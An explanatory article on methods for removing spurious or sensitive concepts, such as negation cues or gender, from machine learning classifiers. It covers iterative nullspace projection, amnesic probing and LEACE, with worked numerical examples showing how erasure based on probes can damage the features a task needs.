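# Limits of methods for removing spurious or sensitive concepts from machine learning classifiers

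## What does it mean to remove a concept from a classifier?

Removing a concept from a machine learning classifier means trying to stop it from relying on a property of its input that it should ignore. A classifier takes an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a job application, and labels it with a category. Developers train it on labelled examples, and it learns to use whatever predicts the labels, including properties the developers would not want it to use. For example, a classifier trained to find suitable job applicants may use their gender, and one trained to recognise birds may use the scenery behind them.

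Most modern classifiers work in two steps. An encoder, usually a large neural network, turns the input into a list of numbers called the representation. The last layer then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label based on the total. The main task is what the classifier is supposed to predict, and the concept is the property it is supposed to ignore.

People remove concepts from classifiers for two reasons. A spurious concept predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere, so removing it should make the classifier more accurate on new data. A sensitive concept, such as race or gender, is one whose influence on a decision is considered unfair or restricted by law. Removing a sensitive concept can reduce accuracy. For example, an employer may have to keep gender out of a hiring decision even when gender reliably predicts the label.

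### Three datasets

MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The classifier has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, argue that the workers took shortcuts. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of "A boy in a large pool", which becomes "Nobody is in a pool". Words like *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* are therefore correlated with the contradiction label. By the counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*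 (2023), 76% of the training pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one.

Gururangan and colleagues also trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It still got about 53% of MultiNLI right, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. The task is to compare two sentences, so a classifier that does this well from the hypothesis alone must be exploiting habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses.

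In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to contain a shortcut. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart, and the background is the spurious concept. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They first used standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average error on the training data without correcting for any concept. The classifier's average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was only 60.0%. For MultiNLI, the corresponding figures were 82.5% and 65.7%. The Waterbirds classifier labelled every training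 image correctly, including the rare ones, but had not learned enough from the rare images to handle new ones like them.

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied a sensitive concept, gender. They collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict from the text which of 28 occupations each person had. One classifier, based only on which words occurred in each biography, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. As a result, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it correctly identified. Across occupations, errors tended to be more common for whichever gender was already in the minority.

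### A thousand applicants

To compare the usual measures, suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 400 of the men but only 100 of the women are suited to it. A classifier that predicts who is suited partly uses gender, so it does well on suited men and unsuited women but badly on unsuited men and suited women.

| Group | Applicants | Accuracy | Predicted suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited men | 400 | 95% | 380 |
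| Unsuited women | 400 | 95% | 20 |
| Suited women | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Unsuited men | 100 | 60% | 40 |

The predictive correlation, κ, is the share of examples in which the task label and the concept label agree. If we pair "suited" with "man" and "unsuited" with "woman", the labels agree for 800 of the 1,000 applicants, so κ is 0.8. When both labels are balanced, as here, 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means that they always agree. At 0.8, a classifier that accepted every man and rejected every woman would be right 80% of the time.

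The 100 suited women and 100 unsuited men form the minority group because they do not fit the usual link between gender and wearing a suit. The term does not refer to minorities in society. Average accuracy is (380 + 380 + 60 + 60) / 1,000, or 88%. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of task label and concept value, is 60%.

To assess fairness, researchers often start with the demographic parity gap, the difference between groups in how often they receive the favourable prediction. The classifier accepts 420 of the 500 men and 80 of the 500 women, so the gap is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. A classifier that made no mistakes would still have a gap of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, because 400 of the men are suited and only 100 of the women.

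The true-positive-rate gap compares groups using only the people who merit the favourable prediction. Here 95% of suited men and 60% of suited women receive it, so the gap is 0.35. A perfect classifier would have no gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues used this measure for the surgeons and found a gap of 16.5 percentage points. The measure assumes that the labels are correct, so if "suited" itself records past discrimination, a gap of zero is weak evidence that the classifier is fair.

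### Why dropping the field is not enough

The obvious method is to delete the input field that states the concept, such as the gender entry on an application, before the application reaches the classifier. Projection methods, such as SPLICE from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), keep the input unchanged but project the representation so that it no longer varies along the directions that predict the concept. Adversarial training trains a second classifier to predict the concept from the representation, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. Reweighting methods give rare training examples more weight, and data-editing methods add examples that break the link between the concept and the label.

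Dropping the field that records a concept doesn't remove the concept from a classifier, because other inputs carry the same information. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this redundant encoding and gives the example of a Facebook profile. Deleting the entries for sex and for "interested in men/women" hardly hides a person's sexual orientation if years of online activity remain. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls features that correlate with a protected attribute "proxies". A proxy can be a single item, such as a first name, or a combination of items that reveal little separately, such as a browsing history.

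To measure how much information about gender remains after scrubbing, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as *Mr* and *Ms* from the biographies, then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. They balanced the sample by gender and occupation, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The two types of classifier they trained reached 65.5% and 68.2%. Words like *women*, *husband* and *mother* were the most predictive, but so much of the vocabulary correlates with gender that the team thought it unfeasible to delete all of it. They compare scrubbing to an orchestra audition behind a curtain, where the jury can still hear the candidates' shoes. Scrubbing did reduce the gaps in true positive rate between genders, with little change in accuracy at predicting occupation, but the gaps stayed very large in some occupations.

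The same leak occurs when language models read résumés. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, studied anonymised résumés set in Singapore and found that the languages an applicant listed were enough to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities gave hints about gender. Deleting the languages may not prevent this. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 résumés that all listed only English and varied only a passage on community involvement, activities and interests. Nine language models still identified the intended ethnic or cultural background about 76% of the time. Their accuracy was 100% when the cues were explicit and fell to between 9% and 69%, depending on the model, when the cues were faintest.

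Some concepts also leak more than others. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that in German résumés written by language models, gender was still easy to recover after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording, while ethnicity was only weakly recoverable.

Negation is part of the sentence, so there is no separate field to drop. Removing *nobody* from "Nobody is in a pool" changes the sentence's meaning, so its label may no longer be correct. Negation sometimes does make two sentences contradict each other. The classifier's mistake is to predict contradiction just because a negation word is present.

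### What would count as success

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, define successful removal causally. A feature, meaning one of the numbers in the representation, derives from the concept if changing the concept, and changing the input to match, changes that number. Removal succeeds if the new representation contains no such features and the features that serve the main task are undamaged. In practice, they would accept some remaining trace of the concept, but not a method that removes task features because they correlate with it.

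Much of the literature aims at concept erasure, which means changing a representation so that nobody can predict the concept from it. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) adds the usual condition that the representation should keep its other information. Researchers check for erasure with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the representation. If no classifier of a given kind, such as linear, can predict the concept better than guessing from its base rate, the representation is said to be guarded against that kind of classifier.

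Causal removal and erasure lead to different conclusions about the applicants. Suppose the representation is a single number that measures suitability perfectly and would stay the same if an applicant's gender changed. Under Kumar and colleagues' definition, there is nothing to remove. Yet a probe that guesses "man" for everyone suited and "woman" for everyone else will be right 80% of the time, against a base rate of 50%. The only way to bring the probe down to the base rate is to make the measure of suitability less accurate. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) acknowledges that when the information worth keeping is statistically entangled with the concept, no method can both erase the concept perfectly and preserve that information perfectly.

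A probe can seem to detect a concept that is absent from a classifier's representation. Kumar and colleagues found this when they trained a MultiNLI classifier only on pairs without negation words, so that nothing in training would lead it to represent negation, and then probed its representation for negation. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the probe's data (κ = 0.5), the probe did no better than chance. Its accuracy rose with κ because it was using the contradiction features instead.

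The causal definition has its own difficulty, because "changing the concept" is clear for some concepts and unclear for others. Adding padding to a sentence changes its length, but it is less clear what changing gender would involve. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the biographies and swapped the other gender indicators, such as *he* and *she*, and between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. As they point out, this shows what the classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's words, but not what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender, since schooling, specialism and much else might then have differed too.

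### Present, or used?

A representation can contain a concept that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose the representation holds two numbers, q for qualifications and g for gender, and the last layer computes 1 × q + 0 × g. Any probe will be able to recover gender from the representation, but the predictions don't depend on it. If the weight on g were 0.5, the predictions would depend on gender, but the probe's accuracy would be the same because it uses only the representation. Kumar and colleagues criticize earlier work on these grounds for counting adversarial training as a failure whenever a probe could still recover the concept.

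The résumé study by Chen and Xiao may be a case of this. The models could usually name an applicant's background, but when they scored applicants for suitability, any shared difference between minority and Anglo versions of a résumé was less than 0.13 points out of 100. However, most of the models shortlisted everybody and their scores were close together, which weakens this as evidence of fair treatment because a real preference would have been hard to detect.

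Tests of use can also suggest that a model uses a concept when it doesn't. When Chen and Xiao made the models choose between two résumés, the selection rates suggested severe discrimination, with a ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo applicants. The effect disappeared once the models could declare a tie. When forced to choose, they had mostly picked the résumé that came first.

A classifier can use a concept without producing a performance gap between groups. In Bias in Bios, one classifier gave weight to the word *women* even in occupations where it recognised men and women about equally well.

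To measure use, Kumar and colleagues propose the spuriousness score. It compares a classifier with a clean classifier, one that performs the same main task without using the concept at all:

spuriousness score = |1 − (classifier's accuracy on the minority group) / (clean classifier's accuracy on the minority group)|

They obtain the clean classifier by training on examples that all share one value of the concept, such as sentence pairs without negation words. Because the concept never varies in these examples, the classifier cannot learn to use it to tell the labels apart. If a clean classifier gets 80% of the minority applicants right, the classifier in the table, which gets 60% right, has a score of |1 − 0.60/0.80| = 0.25. A score of zero means that the two classifiers are equally accurate on minority applicants.

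The score uses the minority group because average accuracy can be higher for the wrong classifier. Suppose the clean classifier also gets 80% of the other applicants right. Its average accuracy is then 80%, eight points below that of the classifier that relies on gender, so anyone choosing by average accuracy on these applicants would keep the wrong one.

To check the spuriousness score, Kumar and colleagues built artificial sentences in which the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. They could then change the length directly and measure how the prediction changed. The score's correlation with this direct measure was 0.83, or 0.95 when they made the labels noisier.

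However, the score can be high even when a classifier doesn't use the concept. A classifier that tossed a coin for each applicant would ignore gender, but it would get 50% of the minority group right and so score |1 − 0.50/0.80| = 0.375, worse than the classifier that uses gender. Anything that lowers accuracy on the minority group raises the score, including damage to the features that the main task needs. A high score after attempted removal may therefore mean that the classifier still uses the concept, or that the removal method has damaged the classifier.

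## Why does projecting out a concept damage the task?

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) erases a concept from the representation of a classifier after training is over. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced it for purposes such as keeping gender out of hiring decisions. In earlier projection methods, a person had to choose which directions to remove. INLP learns them from data, in five steps:

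1. Run the training examples through the encoder and collect their representations.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the concept. The probe gives each representation z the score w · z, where w is its list of weights, and predicts one concept value for positive scores and the other for negative ones.
3. Subtract from each representation the part that lies along w. The new representation is z − (ŵ · z)ŵ, where ŵ is w scaled to length 1.
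4. Train a new probe on what remains, project again, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common concept value.
5. Keep the encoder fixed and retrain the last layer on the projected representations.

After step 3 the old probe gives every example a score of zero, so it can no longer separate the two concept values. The vectors that a probe scores as zero form its null space, which gives the method its name. This projection moves the representations less than any other projection onto that null space.

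One round of projection is rarely enough, because a network can encode a concept in many directions at once. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A linear probe initially separated strongly male-associated words from strongly female-associated ones with 100% accuracy. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between *he* and *she*, reduced accuracy to 80.7%. Ten rounds of INLP reduced it to 54.4%, and 35 rounds to 49.3%, which is no better than chance.

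The effect on the main task varied with the representation. On the Bias in Bios biographies, INLP lowered accuracy at predicting occupations from 80.9% to 75.2% with representations from BERT, a language model, but raised it from 78.2% to 80.1% with simple word counts.

A more controlled experiment linked the damage to the correlation between the concept and the task label. The classifier predicted the sentiment of tweets, and the concept to remove was the author's race. When each race accounted for half of the tweets in each sentiment class, INLP lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When one race accounted for 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Part of that drop is expected, since removal took away a useful shortcut. But before removal, accuracy was 76% on the data where race was no help, 9 points higher than 67%, so roughly half of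 the 17-point drop looks like damage to features that the task needs.

### Why a probe picks up task features

Each projection is only as good as the probe behind it. If w points along the concept alone, step 3 deletes the concept alone. It is no surprise that a probe will also use task features when they make it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues proved something stronger in their Lemma 3.1: a probe can put weight on task features even when the concept's own features already predict the concept perfectly, so that there is no accuracy to gain. The lemma makes these assumptions:

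- The encoder is frozen, and its representation splits cleanly into task features and concept features.
- A linear rule that uses only the concept features gets every concept label right.
- The representations are centred on zero, so the probe needs no constant term.
- Among the examples closest to the clean probe's decision boundary, the task features also separate the two concept values.

A probe is clean if it uses only concept features. A probe's margin is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example, and the maximum-margin probe is the one with the largest margin. Even ordinary logistic regression approaches this solution if it runs long enough on data that a linear rule can separate.

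Six examples illustrate the lemma. Each is a pair of numbers, a task feature followed by a concept feature, and the sign of each number gives the corresponding label. The concept is present in (1, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3) and absent in (−1, −1), (−1, −2) and (1, −3). The task and concept labels agree in four of the six examples, so κ is 0.67.

The clean probe has weights (0, 1) and classifies all six examples correctly. The nearest are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so its margin is 1. Tilting the probe towards the task feature by an angle θ changes its weights to (sin θ, cos θ). The distance from (1, 1) to the boundary becomes cos θ + sin θ, which is 1.16 at 10 degrees. The same tilt brings the boundary closer to (−1, 3), whose two features have opposite signs, but only reduces its distance from 3 to 2.78. The margin keeps growing until 45 degrees, where (1, 1) and (−1, 3) are both 1.41 from the boundary.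 The maximum-margin probe is therefore (0.5, 0.5), which weights the two features equally even though the clean probe is just as accurate.

The general proof uses the same tilt. Write z_p for the concept features, z_m for the task features and w for the clean probe's weights, scaled so that the nearest examples score exactly 1 (or −1 if they lack the concept). The tilted probe is

c(z) = cos θ (w · z_p) + sin θ ‖w‖ (e · z_m)

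where e is a direction of length 1 along which the task features separate the nearest examples. Its weights have the same length as before, so comparing margins only requires comparing scores. For a small angle, the nearest examples lose about θ²/2 from the first term and gain an amount proportional to θ from the second. If θ is small enough, the gain is larger than the loss. All the other examples started with room to spare, so a sufficiently small tilt cannot make any of them the new weak point. Some tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one, and the maximum-margin probe cannot be clean.

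The position of the minority group matters as much as its size. Suppose (−1, 3) and (1, −3) moved to (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Task and concept would still agree in four of the six cases, but tilting the probe would now bring those two examples closer to the boundary, so the clean probe would have the largest margin. Kumar and colleagues prove that with only one concept feature, the last assumption in the list is necessary as well as sufficient. They use κ in their experiments because they can measure it without knowing which features belong to the task, but κ is only a proxy for this geometric condition.

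The argument also works with task and concept swapped, so a classifier for the main task can rely on a spurious concept even when the task features alone would give perfect accuracy.

### What the projection does

A clean task classifier that predicts the task label from the sign of the first number gets all six examples right. INLP then projects out the direction of the maximum-margin probe, (0.5, 0.5), turning each example (m, c) into ((m − c)/2, (c − m)/2).

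| Concept | Before projection | After projection | Clean task classifier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Undecided |
| Present | (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) | Wrong |
| Present | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | Right |
| Absent | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | Undecided |
| Absent | (−1, −2) | (0.5, −0.5) | Wrong |
| Absent | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | Right |

The classifier's weights are the same as before, but the first number, which it uses to make predictions, is now (m − c)/2. Its predictions therefore depend on the concept, which they didn't before the projection. For example, changing (1, 2) to (1, −2) would previously have had no effect, but now it moves the first number from −0.5 to 1.5 and flips the prediction.

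Retraining the last layer cannot fix this, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have become the same point and the other points are out of order. The best linear classifier on the projected examples gets four of the six right.

A new probe can also still detect the concept, because the second number has the same sign as the concept in the four examples away from the origin. The next round projects out the direction (−1, 1), which sends all six examples to (0, 0), so no classifier can tell them apart.

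A clean probe in the first round would only have delayed the damage. Projecting out (0, 1) turns the examples into (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which removes the concept feature and leaves the task feature intact. But a probe can still predict the concept correctly for four of the six examples by using the task feature. Since INLP is supposed to continue until no probe beats 50% accuracy, it would then delete the task feature too.

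A refinement by Ravfogel and colleagues corrects the tilt in this example. In each round, they trained the probe only on examples from one randomly chosen task class. Among examples with a positive task label, the first number is always 1, so it cannot help predict the concept, and a probe with a constant term learns the right direction. But real task features usually vary within a class, so they may still correlate with the concept there. Ravfogel and colleagues used this refinement in the tweet experiment, and accuracy still fell to 67%.

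Theorem 3.2 states that if the probe uses both task and concept features, as Lemma 3.1 implies it usually will, the first projection mixes them. Each new task feature then depends partly on the concept, and each new concept feature depends partly on the task. Later projections cannot undo this because a projection discards information and so has no inverse. In the unlikely case that the probe uses only task features, the first projection damages those features and leaves the concept untouched.

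The theorem also covers repeated projection. Each round shortens the representation, unless the representation has no component left along the new probe's direction. After enough rounds, it can shrink to zero.

### What happened to clean classifiers

To test whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the concept, on datasets with different values of κ. A good removal method should leave such classifiers unchanged, so any loss of accuracy counts as damage.

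| Dataset | Main task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain number words? | Sentence length |
| MultiNLI | Does the hypothesis contradict the premise? | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race |

For the three real datasets, the encoder was RoBERTa, a language model that was first fine-tuned on the task. For the synthetic data, each sentence was represented by the sum of its word embeddings, and sentences were lengthened with a meaningless padding word. The main experiments froze the task classifier as well as the encoder, which leaves out step 5 of INLP.

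On the synthetic sentences, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, for every value of κ, and fell sooner when κ was higher. On MultiNLI, accuracy ended at the level of random guessing for every κ above 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, it ended below 60% for the same values of κ.

Projecting out a concept damaged the task because the probes relied on task features, as in the negation example from the first section, and the projection removed those features. This happened when κ was above 0.5.

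The applicants from the first section help explain why accuracy can fall all the way to 50%. Suppose a clean classifier is right for 80% of the applicants in every group. If we use its predictions to guess gender, choosing "man" for everyone it calls suited and "woman" for everyone else, then with κ at 0.8 we are right for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of applicants. Because the task classifier is linear, it is also a linear probe for gender, and INLP has to continue until this probe's accuracy falls to 50%. For a clean classifier that is equally accurate in every group, that happens only when its task accuracy is also 50%.

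Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy on the main task drops, in order to limit the damage, can leave a classifier that relies on the concept more than the original did. Kumar and colleagues tested this rule on the synthetic sentences. At κ = 0.8, when accuracy first dropped, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP began. This increase reflects the mixing that Theorem 3.2 predicts.

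Freezing the task classifier makes these results look worse than they would in normal use, because Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the last layer. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the synthetic sentences, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE, retraining the last layer after every projection. Retraining made the drop smaller but did not restore what the projections had deleted, and the drop was still more than 20% on all three datasets when κ was above 0.8. On the synthetic sentences, stopping early at κ = 0.8 left a shift of about 10 points, compared with 25 when the classifier was frozen.

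The theorem predicts that the representations shrink to zero, but on the real datasets they only became shorter with each round. Kumar and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's representations also contain features unrelated to the concept, which the probes therefore did not find. The task classifier could still fail because the features it needed were among those the probes found.

### Amnesic probing

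Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a concept. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed it in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) because an ordinary probe shows only that a concept is present. They remove the concept with INLP and measure the model's accuracy on its main task again. If accuracy drops, they infer that the model was using the concept.

Elazar and colleagues applied the test to BERT's word predictions. In one experiment, the words were visible in the input, and BERT predicted 94.1% of them correctly. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered this to 61.9%. Removing information about where phrases begin did not reduce accuracy, even though a probe could detect this information with 85% accuracy. They concluded that BERT's word predictions depended on parts of speech but not, at the stage of the network they tested, on phrase boundaries.

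The clean classifiers that Kumar and colleagues tested did not use the concept, yet they lost accuracy when INLP tried to remove it. Amnesic probing would have led to the conclusion that they did use it, so a drop in accuracy is not reliable evidence of use. It is safer to draw a conclusion when accuracy does not drop. If INLP deletes a concept, and perhaps some other information with it, and the predictions stay as accurate as before, the model probably had little need for any of it. The finding about phrase boundaries is therefore better supported than the finding about parts of speech.

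Because INLP might remove too much, Elazar and colleagues included two controls. One removes the same number of random directions and checks that this does less harm than INLP. But a random direction in a representation with several hundred dimensions will seldom line up with the task features, whereas the direction of a probe that has learned to use those features will. A classifier that doesn't use the concept can therefore lose much more accuracy from INLP than from random removal, and the control will seem to confirm that the classifier used the concept.

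The other control gives the true concept labels back to the model, retrains the later layers and checks whether accuracy recovers. This can also mislead when task and concept are correlated. Suppose INLP has reduced the clean classifier for job applicants from 80% accuracy to 50%. If it then receives each applicant's gender, it can learn to accept all the men and reject all the women, which is right 80% of the time. Accuracy has recovered completely, but only because the retrained classifier uses gender, which the original did not.

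In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the BERT study and found that INLP often failed even the random control. They compared it with mean projection, which removes the directions between the average representations of the concept's values. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

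| Property removed | After INLP | After as many random removals | After mean projection | After as many random removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more harm than INLP, so the drop after INLP is not evidence that BERT used those properties. INLP removed too much. For grammatical roles, it projected out 779 directions from a representation of 768 numbers, so some of the directions must have overlapped. Mean projection needed only 41 directions for grammatical roles, and it passed the random control for all three properties. LEACE, which computes the removal from a formula, also passed for all three.

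Elazar and colleagues had obtained a different result for detailed parts of speech, with 12.3% accuracy after INLP and 56.5% after random removal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in training the probes, which affects how many rounds INLP needs. Their own figures come from single runs, although they report similar results when they repeated some of them. Because the test's result can change with the number of rounds, it is not a dependable way to find out what a model uses.

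Their study supports the criticism of INLP but suggests that amnesic probing may work with a more precise removal method. The six examples show why mean projection can do better. The average example with the concept is (0.33, 2) and the average without it is (−0.33, −2), so mean projection removes the direction (1, 6), which is much closer to the concept feature than (0.5, 0.5). The clean task classifier still classifies all six examples correctly afterwards.

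However, mean projection does not solve the problem of correlation. If a representation contains only task features and κ is above 0.5, the average representations for the two concept values differ only because their mixes of task labels differ. The direction between them is then a task direction, and removing it damages the task. Kumar and colleagues showed that the test gives false alarms on models that ignore the concept, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not start from models known to ignore it.

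### How far the result extends

Lemma 3.1 and Theorem 3.2 assume a frozen encoder, task and concept features that occupy separate parts of the representation, and data that a linear rule can classify perfectly. Trained networks need not satisfy these assumptions. The experiments drop the assumptions about the data and use ordinary training losses, so they provide the evidence that INLP does damage in practice, and the theory offers an explanation.

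The experiments are limited to binary labels and, for each real dataset, a sample of 10,000 examples. Kumar and colleagues tested only two removal methods, INLP and adversarial training, for which their Theorem 3.3 gives a related result. They conjecture, but do not prove, that any probe-based method will fail in similar ways.

Later work has mostly accepted the diagnosis and tried to improve the method. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), which proposed mean projection, compared a single projection with 35 rounds of INLP on gender in word embeddings. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well and changed the relations between other words less. Most of INLP's effects appeared after linear probes could no longer detect gender, which suggests many of its rounds were unnecessary. *Shielded Representations* (2023) avoids shrinking the representation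 by using a nonlinear probe, whose projections do not reduce the number of independent directions.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, address probes that pick up task features more directly. They train a concept probe and a task classifier together and require their directions to be perpendicular. In the six-point example, a concept probe that tilted to (1, 1) would force the task classifier to (1, −1) or (−1, 1), either of which gets two examples wrong and leaves two undecided. Joint training therefore penalizes the tilt, while training the probe alone does not. The method repeats this process to find further directions, uses statistical tests to decide when to stop, and then removes only the concept directions.

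Holstege and colleagues report that this separates task from concept better than existing removal methods on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The improvement depends on task labels and on the assumption that task and concept occupy perpendicular directions, neither of which INLP's basic procedure uses. They acknowledge that a trained network may have mixed task and concept features or dropped one kind. If so, there may be no separate concept direction to remove.

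## What do exact linear erasure methods guarantee?

Exact linear erasure methods remove a concept in one step, without the rounds of trained probes that INLP needs. They calculate a projection from averages and covariances in the training data. They guarantee that the result is linearly guarded, meaning that linear probes cannot recover the concept from it.

Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE), published in 2022, trains a linear probe to predict the concept while training a projection to prevent it from doing so. On BERT representations, it removes almost all the gender information that linear probes can detect, and it changes the representations much less than INLP does. But it still relies on training that may not find the optimal solution.

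*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaces R-LACE's training with a formula that is about a hundred times faster to compute. The formula is based on a proof of what linear guardedness requires.

### Guardedness means zero covariance

A probe learns by minimising a loss, a number that penalises wrong predictions. Most losses in common use are convex, which means that the loss on the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses. For convex losses, Belrose and colleagues proved that three statements are equivalent:

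- No linear probe achieves a lower loss than the best constant guess.
- The average representation is the same for every value of the concept.
- Every number in the representation has zero covariance with the concept.

If the average representation is the same for every concept value, no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. Because the loss is convex, replacing each example's score with the average score for its concept value cannot raise the average loss. Because the probe is linear, each of these average scores is the probe's score on the average representation for that concept value. Those representations are equal, so the replacement gives every example the same score, and this constant guess does at least as well as the probe.

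If the averages differ, a linear probe can do better than the best constant guess. At that guess, the slope of the usual logistic loss with respect to each weight is proportional to the difference between the averages, so some small change to the weights lowers the loss.

The link to covariance is a single line of algebra. For the i-th number in the representation X and the concept value j,

Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) × (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i])

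where Z_j is 1 if the concept has value j and 0 otherwise. The covariance is zero exactly when the average for that value equals the overall average.

This makes erasure easy to check using Σ_XZ, the matrix of covariances between representation and concept. Multiplying the representation by a matrix P also multiplies these covariances by P, so the edit guards the concept if and only if PΣ_XZ = 0. This means the kernel of P (the set of directions it sends to zero) must contain every column of Σ_XZ. For a concept with two values, those columns span a single direction.

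Belrose and colleagues had to remove only 17 dimensions for the 18 parts of speech in one of their BERT experiments. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still detect some part-of-speech information.

Two older methods, mean projection and spectral attribute removal (SAL), also meet the condition. SAL finds the main directions of Σ_XZ and removes them by orthogonal projection, which guards the concept as long as it removes all of them. The two methods are the same for a concept with two values.

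### The smallest edit that works

Many edits satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0, including one that sets every representation to zero. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) chooses the edit that changes the representation least:

minimise E‖PX − X‖² subject to Cov(PX, Z) = 0

The solution is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X])

LEACE first centres the representation and multiplies it by W, a whitening matrix that makes its components uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Q then keeps only the part that lies in the span of the columns of WΣ_XZ, which is the part correlated with the concept. W⁺ converts that part back to the original scale, and LEACE subtracts it from the original representation. The same formula is optimal for ordinary Euclidean distance and for distances that weight some directions more than others.

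For a concept with two values, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − a × (u · (x − E[X])) / (u · a)

where a is the vector of covariances with the concept and u = Σ_XX⁻¹a, with Σ_XX the covariance matrix of the representation. Every example moves along the same direction, a, and u determines how far.

In the job applicant example, each applicant has two features, (s, g), where s is 1 for the suited and −1 for the unsuited, and g is 1 for men and −1 for women. The two features agree for 800 of the 1,000 applicants, so their covariance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The covariances with gender are then a = (0.6, 1), and the formula gives u = (0, 1). LEACE subtracts g × (0.6, 1) from each applicant's features, which leaves (q, 0), where q = s − 0.6g.

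| Group | Applicants | (s, g) before | q after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited men | 400 | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| Unsuited women | 400 | (−1, −1) | −0.4 |
| Suited women | 100 | (1, −1) | 1.6 |
| Unsuited men | 100 | (−1, 1) | −1.6 |

The average of q is zero for men, since 400 × 0.4 = 100 × 1.6, and it is zero for women for the same reason. The representation is therefore linearly guarded, but we can still use the sign of q to determine who is suited.

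But q depends on gender, which s did not before the edit. A suited woman now scores four times as high as an equally suited man. Under the causal definition of removal, the right edit would have been to delete g and leave s unchanged. That would not have guarded gender, because s has a covariance of 0.6 with it. LEACE brings the covariance to zero by adding an adjustment for gender in the opposite direction.

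In the same example, guessing "man" whenever q is positive and "woman" otherwise is right for 80% of applicants. Training a logistic probe will not produce this rule, because the 200 applicants it gets wrong lie four times as far from zero as the 800 it gets right, and the penalty for them cancels the gain. LEACE therefore guarantees that a linear probe trained on a convex loss gets no lower loss than a constant prediction, which is weaker than a guarantee that no linear rule is more than 50% accurate.

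The guarantee also does not carry over to data in which gender and suitability are correlated differently. Suppose a second pool has 250 applicants in each of the four groups, so gender and suitability are unrelated. The average of q is then −0.6 for men and 0.6 for women, and guessing "woman" only when q is above 1 is right 75% of the time. In this pool, s alone would have carried no information about gender. Even without such a shift, the guarantee holds only approximately on fresh data, because the covariances are estimated from a finite sample.

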